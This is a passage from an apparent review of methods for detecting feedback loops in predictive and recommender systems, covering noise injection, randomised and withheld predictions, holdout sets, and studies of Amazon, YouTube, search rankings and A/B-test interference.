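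With a natural spread of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.5/(0.1 × 316), or about 0.016. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.03 either side of the estimate, so the engineer can tell a gain of 0.05 from zero, but not a gain of 0.02. Halving the noise doubles the standard error, and the engineer would need four times as many cases to get the same precision.

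Scores may vary much more than this from page to page. If their spread is 2, the standard error rises to 0.063. But today's score usually predicts tomorrow's well, so Wager and colleagues first predict tomorrow's score from today's and subtract that prediction from the actual score. If this leaves a spread of 0.5, the standard error is 0.016 again. Without the subtraction, the same precision would require 16 times as many pages.

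The method requires no theory of how the feedback works, so engineers can leave it running as an alarm while they change other parts of the system. It can still miss some loops. An effect that takes a week to arrive won't appear in the next day's scores, though engineers can also regress later scores on older noise to look for it. The analysis also treats the model as fixed. If noisy scores affect the training data, retraining may change all pages' scores together, and comparing pages can't reveal a change they share. Recommender experiments often have this problem, as the next section explains.

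### Curves and jumps

Feedback is often not proportional to the prediction. If the search engine features only pages with a score above zero, a little noise matters for a page at 0.05 and does nothing for a page at 3. Wager and colleagues handle this by comparing the feedback from the score a page actually received with the average over all the scores the noise might have given it:

f(prediction + noise) − average of f(prediction + noise) over all possible noise

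Apart from random error, this equals the part of tomorrow's score that they couldn't predict from today's score. They model f as a smooth curve, with a jump wherever they have reason to expect one, and fit it by least squares. Each page gives information about the curve only near its own score, but many pages together cover most of it.

We can't use the noise to measure the curve's overall height. If publishing any score, high or low, raised tomorrow's score by the same amount, the scores of pages with positive and negative noise would rise equally. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero. A flat curve therefore means that the value of the score makes no difference, but publishing a score could still have an effect.

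The pilot study used logs from a real search classifier, but the researchers added the feedback artificially. They used half of about 100,000 records to fit the model and the other half to simulate feedback over five periods. About six rules created the loop. Under each rule, if a certain feature was high and the published score was above zero, the feature rose by a random amount in the next period. The noise added to the predictions had a spread of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, where adding 0.1 moves a prediction of 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent.

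These rules broke the method's main assumption, because the boost depended on the feature as well as the score. The fitted curve still had the right general shape, though it was not perfect. In six further simulations, with noise of 0.25, the method also fitted the curve well, including one with no feedback. The pilot is good evidence that small amounts of noise can reveal a loop in realistic data, but it doesn't show whether the live search engine had one.

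Noise also makes every published prediction slightly worse. Wager and colleagues compare the squared error from ignoring a linear loop with the error from estimating the loop and correcting for it:

error if ignored = β² × average squared prediction

error if corrected = (standard error of β)² × average squared prediction + variance of the noise

Suppose the average squared prediction is 4 and the standard error is 0.016. Ignoring a gain of 0.05 adds 0.010 to the average squared error, while correcting it adds 0.011, so correcting it is slightly worse. Ignoring a gain of 0.2 adds 0.16, so the noise is well worth adding.

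### The checkerboard detector

The checkerboard detector of Gower-Winter and colleagues looks for predictions that change which cases arrive later. For a task with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of one feature into regions and give neighbouring regions opposite labels, whatever the model would have predicted. In the standard version, every case below zero gets one label and every case above zero gets the other.
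2. Swap the labels after 1,000 cases, and keep swapping. A stream of 100,000 cases provides 100 such trials.
3. In each trial, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100. For each class, record how the density of correctly labelled cases changed, and do the same for wrongly labelled ones.
4. Use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

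If correct labels attract similar cases, correctly labelled cases become more common during each trial. After the swap, different cases are correctly labelled, and those become more common instead. Drift from an outside cause, such as a recession, is unlikely to change direction every 1,000 cases, just when the labels change.

The table shows the share of simulated runs that raised an alarm in two of the experiments. Loop strength is how much each label changes the weight of similar cases in the simulated stream.

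| Strength of the loop | Labels make similar cases rarer | Labels attract similar cases, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector rarely misses a strong loop, but it detects a loop of strength 0.0001 no more often than it raises a false alarm when there is no loop. Across all the experiments, it raised a false alarm in between 0 and 20 per cent of runs without a loop. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but they set each test's threshold at 1 per cent, so 20 per cent is far more than that threshold would lead one to expect.

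The length of a trial is a compromise. Longer trials detect more because the loop has more time to build up, but detection falls sharply if outside conditions change suddenly more than once per trial. If a group of cases happens to drift from one region into the next during a trial, that drift can also look like feedback or hide it.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also added feedback loops to existing data on drinking water, loans and credit card fraud. Detection was nearly perfect for water and loans except at the weakest setting. On the credit card data, the detector failed at every strength because only 0.172 per cent of the transactions were in the rarer class. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 cases would contain any.

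The detector also needs to control most of the stream. When it shared the cases with the threshold classifier from the tests of drift detectors, detection fell from 100 per cent to 58 per cent once the classifier handled a quarter of them, and to 4 per cent when it handled half. That classifier soon brings the stream to a stable state. A classifier that guessed at random caused no drift of its own, and it could handle up to three-quarters of the cases before detection fell significantly. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the test has to be run before the system settles. They suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

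Forcing labels on regions means making many wrong predictions on purpose. Over a full cycle, each region gets each of the two labels half the time, so about half of the forced labels are wrong. A hospital could not accept that many errors, though a video site might for a while.

### Random predictions and a chi-squared test

Gower-Winter and Krempl designed a simpler test of whether predictions change their own outcomes, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The operator tosses a coin for each case, predicts "yes" or "no" accordingly, and waits for the outcomes. A chi-squared test then checks whether the outcome rates in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The operator can do this while collecting data to train a model, before the model exists.

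If the outcome rates after the two predictions are p₀ and p₁, the formula for the number of cases is

cases per group = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

The chi-squared statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If 10 per cent of borrowers default after a prediction of "safe" and 12 per cent after a prediction of "risky", the formula gives 3.84 × 0.3916/0.0008, or about 1,880 borrowers per group.

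This number of borrowers is too small for reliable detection, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it as the minimum needed. A typical experiment of this size produces a result exactly at the threshold, so random variation leaves about half of all experiments below it. To detect the difference 80 per cent of the time, a common standard in medical trials, the lender needs roughly twice as many borrowers.

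| Outcome rates | Cases per group from the formula (about 50% detection) | Cases per group for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl call combinations of rates that are too close to tell apart with the cases available "regions of indistinguishability". Even with 10,000 borrowers per group and a default rate of about 10 per cent, the lender would miss a difference of 1 percentage point more than a fifth of the time.

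Gower-Winter and Krempl also compared OPAB with Adam and colleagues' test for a change in the true positive rate. OPAB detected the effect more consistently with a tenth of each dataset than the other test did with all of it. However, OPAB's advantage comes from making many more harmful predictions. Only wrong predictions could change outcomes in these simulations, so an accurate model produced few effects to detect, whereas predictions made by coin flip are wrong half the time. The comparison is also a little uncertain because the researchers had to rebuild the older test from its description, without the original code.

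A negative result from OPAB doesn't rule out an effect. Suppose that when patients are labelled "high-risk", half of them get extra care and their death rate falls from 14 to 10 per cent. Doctors give up on the other half, whose death rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The average is 12 per cent with or without the label, so the chi-squared test finds no difference. Testing each half separately would reveal both effects, but the hospital would have to know how to divide the patients, and each test would include fewer of them.

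### A test on a shopping site

Gower-Winter and Krempl also used real data, which Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) had released for a different purpose in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. The data come from a seven-day experiment in November 2019 on ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion shopping site. For each display of recommendations, the site chose at random between a learning algorithm and a policy that picked items with equal probability. The log records the probability that each item would appear in each position, and whether the user clicked.

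Gower-Winter and Krempl used the random part of the log. They treated an item's position on the page, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. For men's clothing the p-value was 0.014, so a difference this large would be unusual if position had no effect. For women's clothing it was 0.87, so there was no sign of an effect.

The effect for men's clothing was tiny. The same test, run on random samples of the data, detected it in 5 per cent of samples of 1,000 cases, which is no better than the false alarm rate. The detection rate rose to 9 per cent for samples of 10,000 and 52 per cent for samples of 100,000.

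They attribute this partly to the rarity of clicks. After they discarded non-clicks until half the remaining cases were clicks, samples of 1,000 gave a detection rate of 23 per cent. Discarding cases doesn't reduce the number of displays the experiment needs, though. A balanced sample of 1,000 contains 500 clicks, and at the click rate of 0.51 per cent that Saito and colleagues report for random men's items, the site would need almost 100,000 displays to get them.

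The case study also tests only the effect of position on clicks, and a position on a page is not really a prediction. The random policy ignored clicks when choosing what to show next, so this part of the log can't contain a feedback loop, however much position affects clicks. To find one, the site would have to test whether the extra clicks from a good position change what its learning algorithm recommends later.

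The experiment reduced clicks. In the campaign that covered all items, users clicked on 0.35 per cent of random recommendations and 0.50 per cent of the algorithm's. Applying the differences in click rates to the roughly 2.7 million random displays in all three campaigns gives a loss of about 4,200 clicks in a week.

### Withholding a prediction

A random prediction that loses a click does little harm, but a random prediction of death in a hospital could kill someone. It is usually safer to withhold a real prediction at random than to issue a false one, because withholding it leaves the person making the decision to work as they would have without the model.

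*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether people who have just been arrested can go free until trial. A risk score estimates how likely each person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Only the clerk who assigned the case numbers knew which was coming next, so prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers.

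| In the first 1,891 cases | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without paying bail | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Committed a new crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the score had little overall effect on decisions or behaviour. If so, these decisions could carry little feedback into a future version of the score. But each estimated difference is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, so a modest effect is still possible. They also found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, and effects like these would partly cancel out in the average.

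The Wisconsin trial was one of a series. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another trial in that series, in Utah, where judges make the first decision from written files through an online system. The researchers obtained the police statements and other materials the judges saw, which makes it easier to study why a score changed some decisions and not others.

Withholding predictions can also keep a model up to date. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving a random group of patients without a risk score and training the next version only on them. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can make less likely. If doctors prescribe aspirin to patients with high scores, retraining on all patients would cause the same problem as with the hospital readmission model. Doctors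 would treat the holdout patients according to the best practice available without a score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is not enough to train only on patients who received a score but no treatment. Those patients are not a random sample, since doctors decided not to treat them, perhaps because of the score.

A holdout set also allows the experiment that Wager and colleagues could not easily run. A hospital could train one model on patients with scores and another on patients without them, then compare the two models' predictions for the same people. Apart from sampling error, the difference is the feedback that one round of ordinary retraining would have introduced.

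Doctors can weaken the comparison if they learn how the score works and apply the same reasoning to patients without a score. Assigning whole groups of doctors to one arm or the other would help, where ethically acceptable.

### How many patients to leave out

A larger holdout set gives a better model next time, but more patients go without a score now. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for N patients, n of them held out, as

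total cost = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Suppose k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 100/n, so that a model trained on 100 people is no better than having no score. For 10,000 patients, the best holdout set has 1,000 people and the total cost is 1,900, compared with 10,000 if nobody has a score. For a million patients, the best holdout set has 10,000 people. The share held out falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent because the model's performance depends on the number of people it is trained on, not their share of the population.

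Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use this trade-off to answer the ethical objection that a holdout set deprives some patients of a useful tool. They argue that without a holdout set, the score gradually becomes wrong for everybody. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of never updating the model, or of retraining it on affected records, eventually grows at least in proportion to the population size N. With a well-chosen holdout set and sufficiently frequent updates, the total cost grows only in proportion to N^(2/3).

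This argument depends on what happens to the people held out. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital can't use the method if no patient can acceptably go without a score, and must then settle for a less accurate model. They consider holdouts easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where missing a case is rarely serious and dentists manage well without a score. The calculation also adds up harms across all patients, and someone harmed in the holdout group may not accept that later patients' benefits make up for it.

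### Random decisions in live systems

Some companies already randomise what their systems do, usually to evaluate a model and not to look for feedback.

*We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes how the dating site OkCupid tested false predictions by telling pairs of users with a 30 per cent match that their match was 90 per cent. These pairs sent more first messages than similar pairs who saw the true figure, and were more likely to exchange four messages, which the company counted as a real conversation. The site also told some good matches that they were bad. Conversations were most likely between good matches who were told they were good. Bad matches who were told they were good were about as likely to have a conversation as good matches who were told they were bad.

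By the company's own measures, the match percentage had always predicted conversations well. The experiment showed that this was partly because the company displayed the percentage to users. Rudder doesn't say whether the messages affected later match percentages, so this is again evidence of an effect in one direction, not of a feedback loop.

OkCupid told the users their correct percentages after the experiment. Fortune (2014) objected that the site had in effect lied to people it had promised to match with the most compatible partners. The Wisconsin experiment, which Harvard's ethics board approved, avoided this problem because no judge saw a false score.

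In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains why a model that blocks suspicious payments is hard to retrain. Nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so a model retrained a year later learns from data that no longer contain the most obvious fraud, and it performs worse. The payment company Stripe solved this by letting through a small random share of the payments its model would have blocked. It applied randomisation only to those payments.

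Manapat uses invented numbers to show how this works. Of a million payments, the model would block 100,000. The company lets 5 per cent of those through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each one stands for 20 similar payments, so the model must be catching about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds got past it with low scores, so it catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 per cent. The company also gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20 when it trains the next model.

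Letting through a fixed 5 per cent wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting through more payments with scores near the cutoff, where the model's predictions are least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. The company can then set a budget, such as $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month, and spend it on the payments that provide the most information. It must record the probability of letting each payment through, because the payment's weight is 1 divided by that probability.

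Very small probabilities can make the estimates unstable. If Stripe lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each payment it allows has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's first estimates jumped as single payments with such large weights entered and left its 90-day window. Fraudsters also try the same card repeatedly, so Stripe has to randomise whole checkout sessions instead of individual payments.

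Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, changed even less of what users saw. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, they occasionally replaced a recommended video on the Chinese video app Kuaishou with one chosen at random from a pool of 7,583, without the users' knowledge. The published data contain 1,186,059 random recommendations to 27,285 people and 322 million normal recommendations from a full month, or fewer than four random recommendations for every thousand normal ones.

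Gao and colleagues wanted unbiased data for evaluating recommenders, but an analyst could also use an experiment like this to look for both halves of a feedback loop. The random videos show how exposure affects watching. If the log also covers what the app recommended afterwards, the analyst can check whether people randomly given a cooking video were later recommended more cooking videos than people randomly given something else.

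### Waiting for the outcome

Clicks can be observed within seconds, but many outcomes take much longer. Stripe waited about 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute fraudulent payments before using the data. The researchers in Wisconsin planned to follow each case for two years. During that time an operator may replace the model, and the results would then apply to a system that no longer exists.

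Gower-Winter and Krempl say that an operator can either wait for every outcome or test only the cases that have finished, but testing early can give a wrong answer. For example, if a high interest rate makes borrowers default sooner without making more of them default, a test after six months will show an effect on the default rate that disappears by the end of the loan.

When effects are small and slow to appear, an adequate experiment can be too expensive or unethical to run. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may then be wrong to deploy the model, unless the operator can detect its effects without intervening.

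## How is feedback found in recommender systems?

A recommender system chooses which items to show each person, such as videos, products or posts, and usually learns from what people click. Its log mixes together what the system showed, what people would have chosen anyway, and any change in their tastes. Suppose the log shows that someone watched two cooking videos a week in January and ten a week in June. The same counts could appear because the site started showing more cooking videos, because the viewer bought an oven in March and searched for recipes, or because the recommendations created a new interest in cooking.

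A recommender system can influence its own training data only through the viewing that its recommendations cause. That viewing can increase even if viewers' tastes don't change.

### Narrower viewing with the same tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used a simulation in which tastes cannot change. Each item has a fixed value to each user, who knows most of that value in advance. The user picks the item with the highest

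expected value × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

An item keeps its full value in first position but only 57 per cent of it in second. An item in second position must therefore be worth 74 per cent more than the one in first to win.

Suppose one person values cooking videos at 0.6 and travel videos at 0.5, and another has the opposite tastes. The site has little data on either of them and puts a travel video first for both. For the first person, the travel video is worth 0.5, while the cooking video's lower position reduces its value to 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34, so they watch the travel video. The second person does too. The site then estimates that both like travel and keeps putting it first. Their viewing histories are now identical, although their tastes haven't changed.

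Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it retrained at every step after the first ten. They found that more passes through the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike, without a matching gain in the value users received. Users whose behaviour converged most tended to get less value.

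People with similar tastes would make similar choices even if the recommendations were perfect, so Chaney and colleagues included an ideal recommender in their experiment that knew everyone's true values. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the experiment and describes the original result as users behaving more alike than they would with perfectly matched recommendations.

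The modellers held tastes fixed, so the simulation can't show whether real tastes change. It does show that narrower viewing alone is not enough evidence of such a change. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing new recommenders on old clicks favours those that resemble the old system, because people made those clicks while choosing among its suggestions.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

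A shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. Without the recommendation, the same shopper might have searched for a hat and reached the same page. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) call such a click a convenience click, and try to separate these clicks from those the recommendation caused.

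The browsing records came from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months in 2013 and 2014. A code in each web address showed whether the visitor had arrived through a recommendation or directly, for example by searching. About 30 per cent of visits came through recommendations.

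The researchers used sudden jumps in demand as natural experiments. They looked for days when a product had at least five times its usual visits, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed nearly constant. Suppose that visits to the gloves rise from 100 to 600 in a day, and clicks from there to the hat rise from 12 to 27. Direct visits to the hat do not change, so interest in hats has apparently not changed either. Then

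caused click rate = (27 − 12) / (600 − 100) = 3%

On an ordinary day with 100 visits, recommendations would therefore cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks, and at least 9 would have happened anyway.

Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 jumps, of which 4,314 met their main condition for steady demand. The results were close to those in the example. The caused click rate was about 3 per cent, and at least 75 per cent of clicks on recommendations would probably have occurred without them.

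A randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site provides a rough check on the Amazon estimate. Recommendations on that site raised page views per user by 5 to 9 per cent. If 30 per cent of Amazon's visits come through recommendations, and recommendations cause a quarter of those visits, removing recommendations would cut visits by 7.5 per cent. Adding them back would raise visits by about 8 per cent, which is within the experiment's range. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the sites differ and the 30 per cent includes types of recommendation that the main analysis left out.

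The method assumes that steady direct traffic means steady demand. It also measures the behaviour of people who arrive during a jump. Curious viewers sent to a product page by a television programme, for example, may be less interested in related products than ordinary shoppers are. If so, the 3 per cent would be too low for ordinary days, and the estimated share of convenience clicks would be too high.

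### The split-door criterion

Large jumps are rare, so *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) introduces a method that does not need them. It divides visits to the recommended product into clicks on the recommendation and direct visits. If cold weather sends people to the gloves and also makes them want the recommended hat, it should increase direct visits to the hat as well. When direct visits to the hat vary independently of visits to the gloves, there is no such common cause, and the ordinary click rate measures the effect of the glove visits.

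The procedure for each product is:

1. Take a period of 15 days and count daily visits to the product, clicks from it to each recommended product, and direct visits to each recommended product.
2. Test whether the first and last of these counts are independent, and discard the pair of products if they are not.
3. For the remaining pairs, divide clicks by visits.

Of more than 114,000 candidates, over 7,000 passed a strict version of the test. Their click rate was 2.6 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for all pairs. This gap again suggests that nearly 75 per cent of the clicks would have happened anyway, a share that ranged from 50 to 80 per cent across product categories. A looser test accepted more than 20,000 candidates, but about a fifth of them were probably invalid.

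The crucial assumption, which Sharma and colleagues call connectedness, is that every hidden cause of both product visits and recommendation clicks also affects direct visits. They think this is plausible on Amazon, where anyone who wants a product can search for it. It would fail for an impulse that people act on only when they see a link. They tested how much such a failure would matter by adding an artificial hidden cause to their data. The error depended on the cause's effect on visits multiplied by its effect on clicks, so a cause that strongly affected only one of them caused little error.

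Both Amazon studies measure only one part of the feedback loop, the effect of recommendations on page visits. The recommendations appear under "Customers who bought this also bought", so visits feed back into recommendations through purchases. The toolbar could not reliably identify purchases because they took place on encrypted pages. If purchases follow the same pattern as visits, an analyst who counted every click on a recommendation as feedback would overestimate the loop gain about fourfold.

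### Recovering tastes from a table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to find a recommender's influence with much less information: a single table of users' ratings, with no dates and no record of what the system had recommended. They write

observed ratings = true ratings + the recommender's contribution

and acknowledge that nobody can separate the two parts without strong assumptions. Theirs describe a recommender that repeatedly suggests items similar to those a user already likes, and users who accept a suggestion with probability α.

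The method first breaks the table into shared patterns of taste, such as a liking for both action films and thrillers. Each pattern has a strength, known in mathematics as a singular value. On these assumptions, the loop amplifies every pattern:

observed strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

This has the same form as the general formula for a lasting change, 1/(1 − gain), with α × true strength² as the loop gain. The loop exaggerates strong patterns much more than weak ones. When α is 1, for example, a true strength of 0.3 becomes 0.33, while 0.6 becomes 0.94. Sinha and colleagues solve the equation for the true strength, rebuild the table, and flag ratings that differ from those expected without a recommender.

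The equation has a solution for any table, including one from people who have never seen a recommendation. If their tastes produced a pattern of strength 0.94, the method would still "correct" it to 0.6. The data do not determine α either, and the researchers set it to 1 for every real dataset. They also assume that the loop gain is below 1.

The method's results on real data are therefore best judged on datasets where we know whether feedback was present. As expected, the method flagged only 4 and 5 per cent of the ratings in two sets of jokes rated without a recommender. In a music experiment, it also flagged less when listeners could not see how often others had downloaded each song (11 per cent) than when they could (15 per cent).

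The figures for film ratings were higher, at 27 per cent for Netflix and 28 to 38 per cent for three versions of the MovieLens dataset. Sinha and colleagues interpret the lower figure for Netflix as a sign that its recommendations matched users' tastes better. It could equally mean that Netflix users followed recommendations less often. Ratings of beer and wine also scored higher than ratings of fine foods, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that drinkers may respond to common features such as a wine's age. If that is right, the method can count shared taste as the influence of a recommender.

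### Bots that follow the recommendations

Feedback is harder to identify on YouTube, where critics have accused the recommender of leading people towards extreme political videos. Panel studies, which follow real users for months, found that viewing of radical content did not increase over time on average, but they had no data on what YouTube had recommended. Audits that used bots, which are programs that imitate users, recorded the recommendations but could not measure what a comparable person would have watched without them.

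Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and ran four bots for each selected history:

1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
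3. The other three chose 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.

The researchers scored each video's partisanship and calculated

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The experiment used 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right content. With repetitions, this gave 1,304 sequences of 120 videos each. The average preference was positive for all three rules, so the recommendations were, on average, less partisan than the person's own viewing. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The bots did not drift towards more extreme content as they watched more.

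This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube, at the time of the study, pulled passive viewers towards extremes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, but their comparison supports this less well. The person was still exposed to YouTube's recommendations when choosing the next 60 videos. Those recommendations may have prompted some of the choices, and years of earlier ones may have shaped the person's tastes. A viewer can also pick the most partisan of 30 suggestions that are moderate on average, which none of the bots was designed to do.

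A second experiment tested the other half of the loop, from viewing to recommendations. Bots with a history of far-right viewing switched to moderate videos, while others continued as before. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. Viewing therefore does affect recommendations, but the effect fades if the viewing stops. Because the experiment used bots, it can't show whether people would stop watching far-right videos.

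### Changes in feelings

To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have to survey them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a field experiment on the social network X. A browser extension intercepted the posts X was about to display, sent them to the researchers' server for scoring, and reordered them. Short surveys appeared in the feed as if they were ordinary posts.

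Changing the order altered affective polarization, which is the difference between how people feel about their own political side and the other. This does not contradict the YouTube results, because people's feelings can change while their viewing habits stay the same, and because the researchers chose the new order themselves instead of testing what X's algorithm would have learned to show. For this to be a feedback loop, people's changed feelings would also have to alter what they later click on and what their feeds then show.

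### Performative power

The studies so far measure influence in different units, such as clicks, ratings and partisanship. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a company can change the behaviour of the people who use its system:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is the behaviour of person u under the current system, z_f(u) is what that person would do if the company took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between the two. The average is over all users.

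Suppose a video site could change its ranking in three ways, which would alter weekly viewing of cooking videos by an average of 2, 3 or 5 minutes per person. Its performative power over this behaviour is 5 minutes, the largest of these averages. An outsider who could test only the first change would know that the power is at least 2 minutes. The formula averages the size of each person's change, so an increase for one person does not cancel a decrease for another.

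Hardt and colleagues show that a company with little performative power gains little by steering people's behaviour instead of learning from existing data. In one of their theoretical markets, competition between two companies offering equivalent services reduces each one's performative power to zero.

They also show how to obtain a lower bound on this power from existing data. A ranking algorithm could swap the first two items on every page, so its power is at least the effect of that swap on clicks. An earlier study of search advertising estimated this effect with a regression discontinuity design and found that moving an advert from second place to first added 4.8 clicks per 1,000 displays, or 21 per cent of the second position's average of about 23. Applying this estimate to all users at once requires that the adverts one person sees do not affect what another person clicks.

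In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured the effect experimentally without the search companies' help. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged results on Google and Bing. The extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it made the change, so users did not see the original order. If someone repeated a search, it kept the same arrangement.

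Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Where the page also had adverts or shopping boxes, their presence and the lower position together reduced the result's clicks by 66 per cent. The effect on Bing was even larger but less certain, because the volunteers seldom used it.

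The experiment assumes that one rearranged page does not change how a person responds to later searches. The searches were numerous but came from a small group of volunteers, who may not behave like other users. Still, random assignment makes this strong evidence that position affects clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did not test whether clicks affect later rankings.

### When both groups train the same model

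A company can A/B test its recommender by randomly giving some users a new algorithm and the rest the old one. But both algorithms usually learn from a shared pool of clicks, so each one's performance depends partly on data the other collected.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They argue that an A/B test should include each algorithm's own feedback loop, because that loop will still exist after the company deploys the algorithm to everyone. The test should exclude feedback between the two algorithms, because only one will remain after launch.

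They looked for this bias in an experiment on a recommender with millions of users. The company had randomly assigned whole countries to the old algorithm or to a new one that promoted recently published content. If the algorithms had been separate, users in the control countries would have had no reason to see more new content. But users viewed more new content in control countries where they watched much of the same material as users in treated countries. In the treated countries, the amount of overlap made almost no difference.

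The proposed explanation is a complete pass through a loop, starting in one country and ending in another:

new content shown in treated countries → viewing there → shared training data → recommendations in control countries → viewing there

Most of the other studies of live platforms described here observe only one of these steps. However, this evidence is correlational, because the company randomised the algorithm but not how much countries' tastes overlapped, and fashions may spread among countries with similar tastes without a recommender. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

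If the explanation is right, an ordinary comparison of the two groups underestimates how much the new algorithm increases viewing of new content, because the control group's viewing of that content also rises.

### Keeping the algorithms apart

Companies can reduce symbiosis bias in several ways, each with a new problem:

| Design | How it separates the algorithms | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Both have less data, and one may suffer more than the other |
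| Splitting users and items | Each algorithm also has its own half of the items | Less data and a smaller choice of items |
| Cluster randomisation | Similar users, such as those in one country, all get the same algorithm | Some overlap between clusters remains, and results are less precise |
| Weighted training | Both algorithms use all the data but weight them differently | The weights must be accurate |

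In Brennan and colleagues' simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, an ordinary A/B test sometimes overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. The first three designs all reduced this bias. In the main settings, splitting both users and items reduced it most, and cluster randomisation reduced it least. But the other two designs could create a bias in the opposite direction by giving the algorithms less to work with, while cluster randomisation did not.

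Separating the training data particularly disadvantages the new algorithm when only a small share of users gets it. The company can compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. It still has to train and store two sets of models, which becomes expensive when it runs many tests at once.

Weighted training avoids discarding data. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, trains an extra model to estimate the probability q that a record came from the treatment group, given its features. If a share p of users is in that group, the weights are

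weight for the new algorithm = q / p

weight for the old algorithm = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

Suppose half the users get each algorithm. The new one recommends long videos 80 per cent of the time and the old one 40 per cent, so long videos make up 60 per cent of the shared data. Two-thirds of the long-video records come from the new algorithm, so they get a weight of (2/3)/0.5 = 1.33 when the new algorithm is trained. Long videos then make up 0.6 × 1.33 = 80 per cent of its weighted training data, the same share as if it had trained only on data from its own recommendations. When the old algorithm is trained, long videos get a weight of 0.67 and make up 40 per cent.

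Si proves that correct weights recover each group's distribution of data, and that no other weighting that does so has a lower variance. In practice, the extra model must estimate q from many features, which Brennan and colleagues consider difficult. Errors in the weights would leave some of the bias in place.

### When the test still picks the better algorithm

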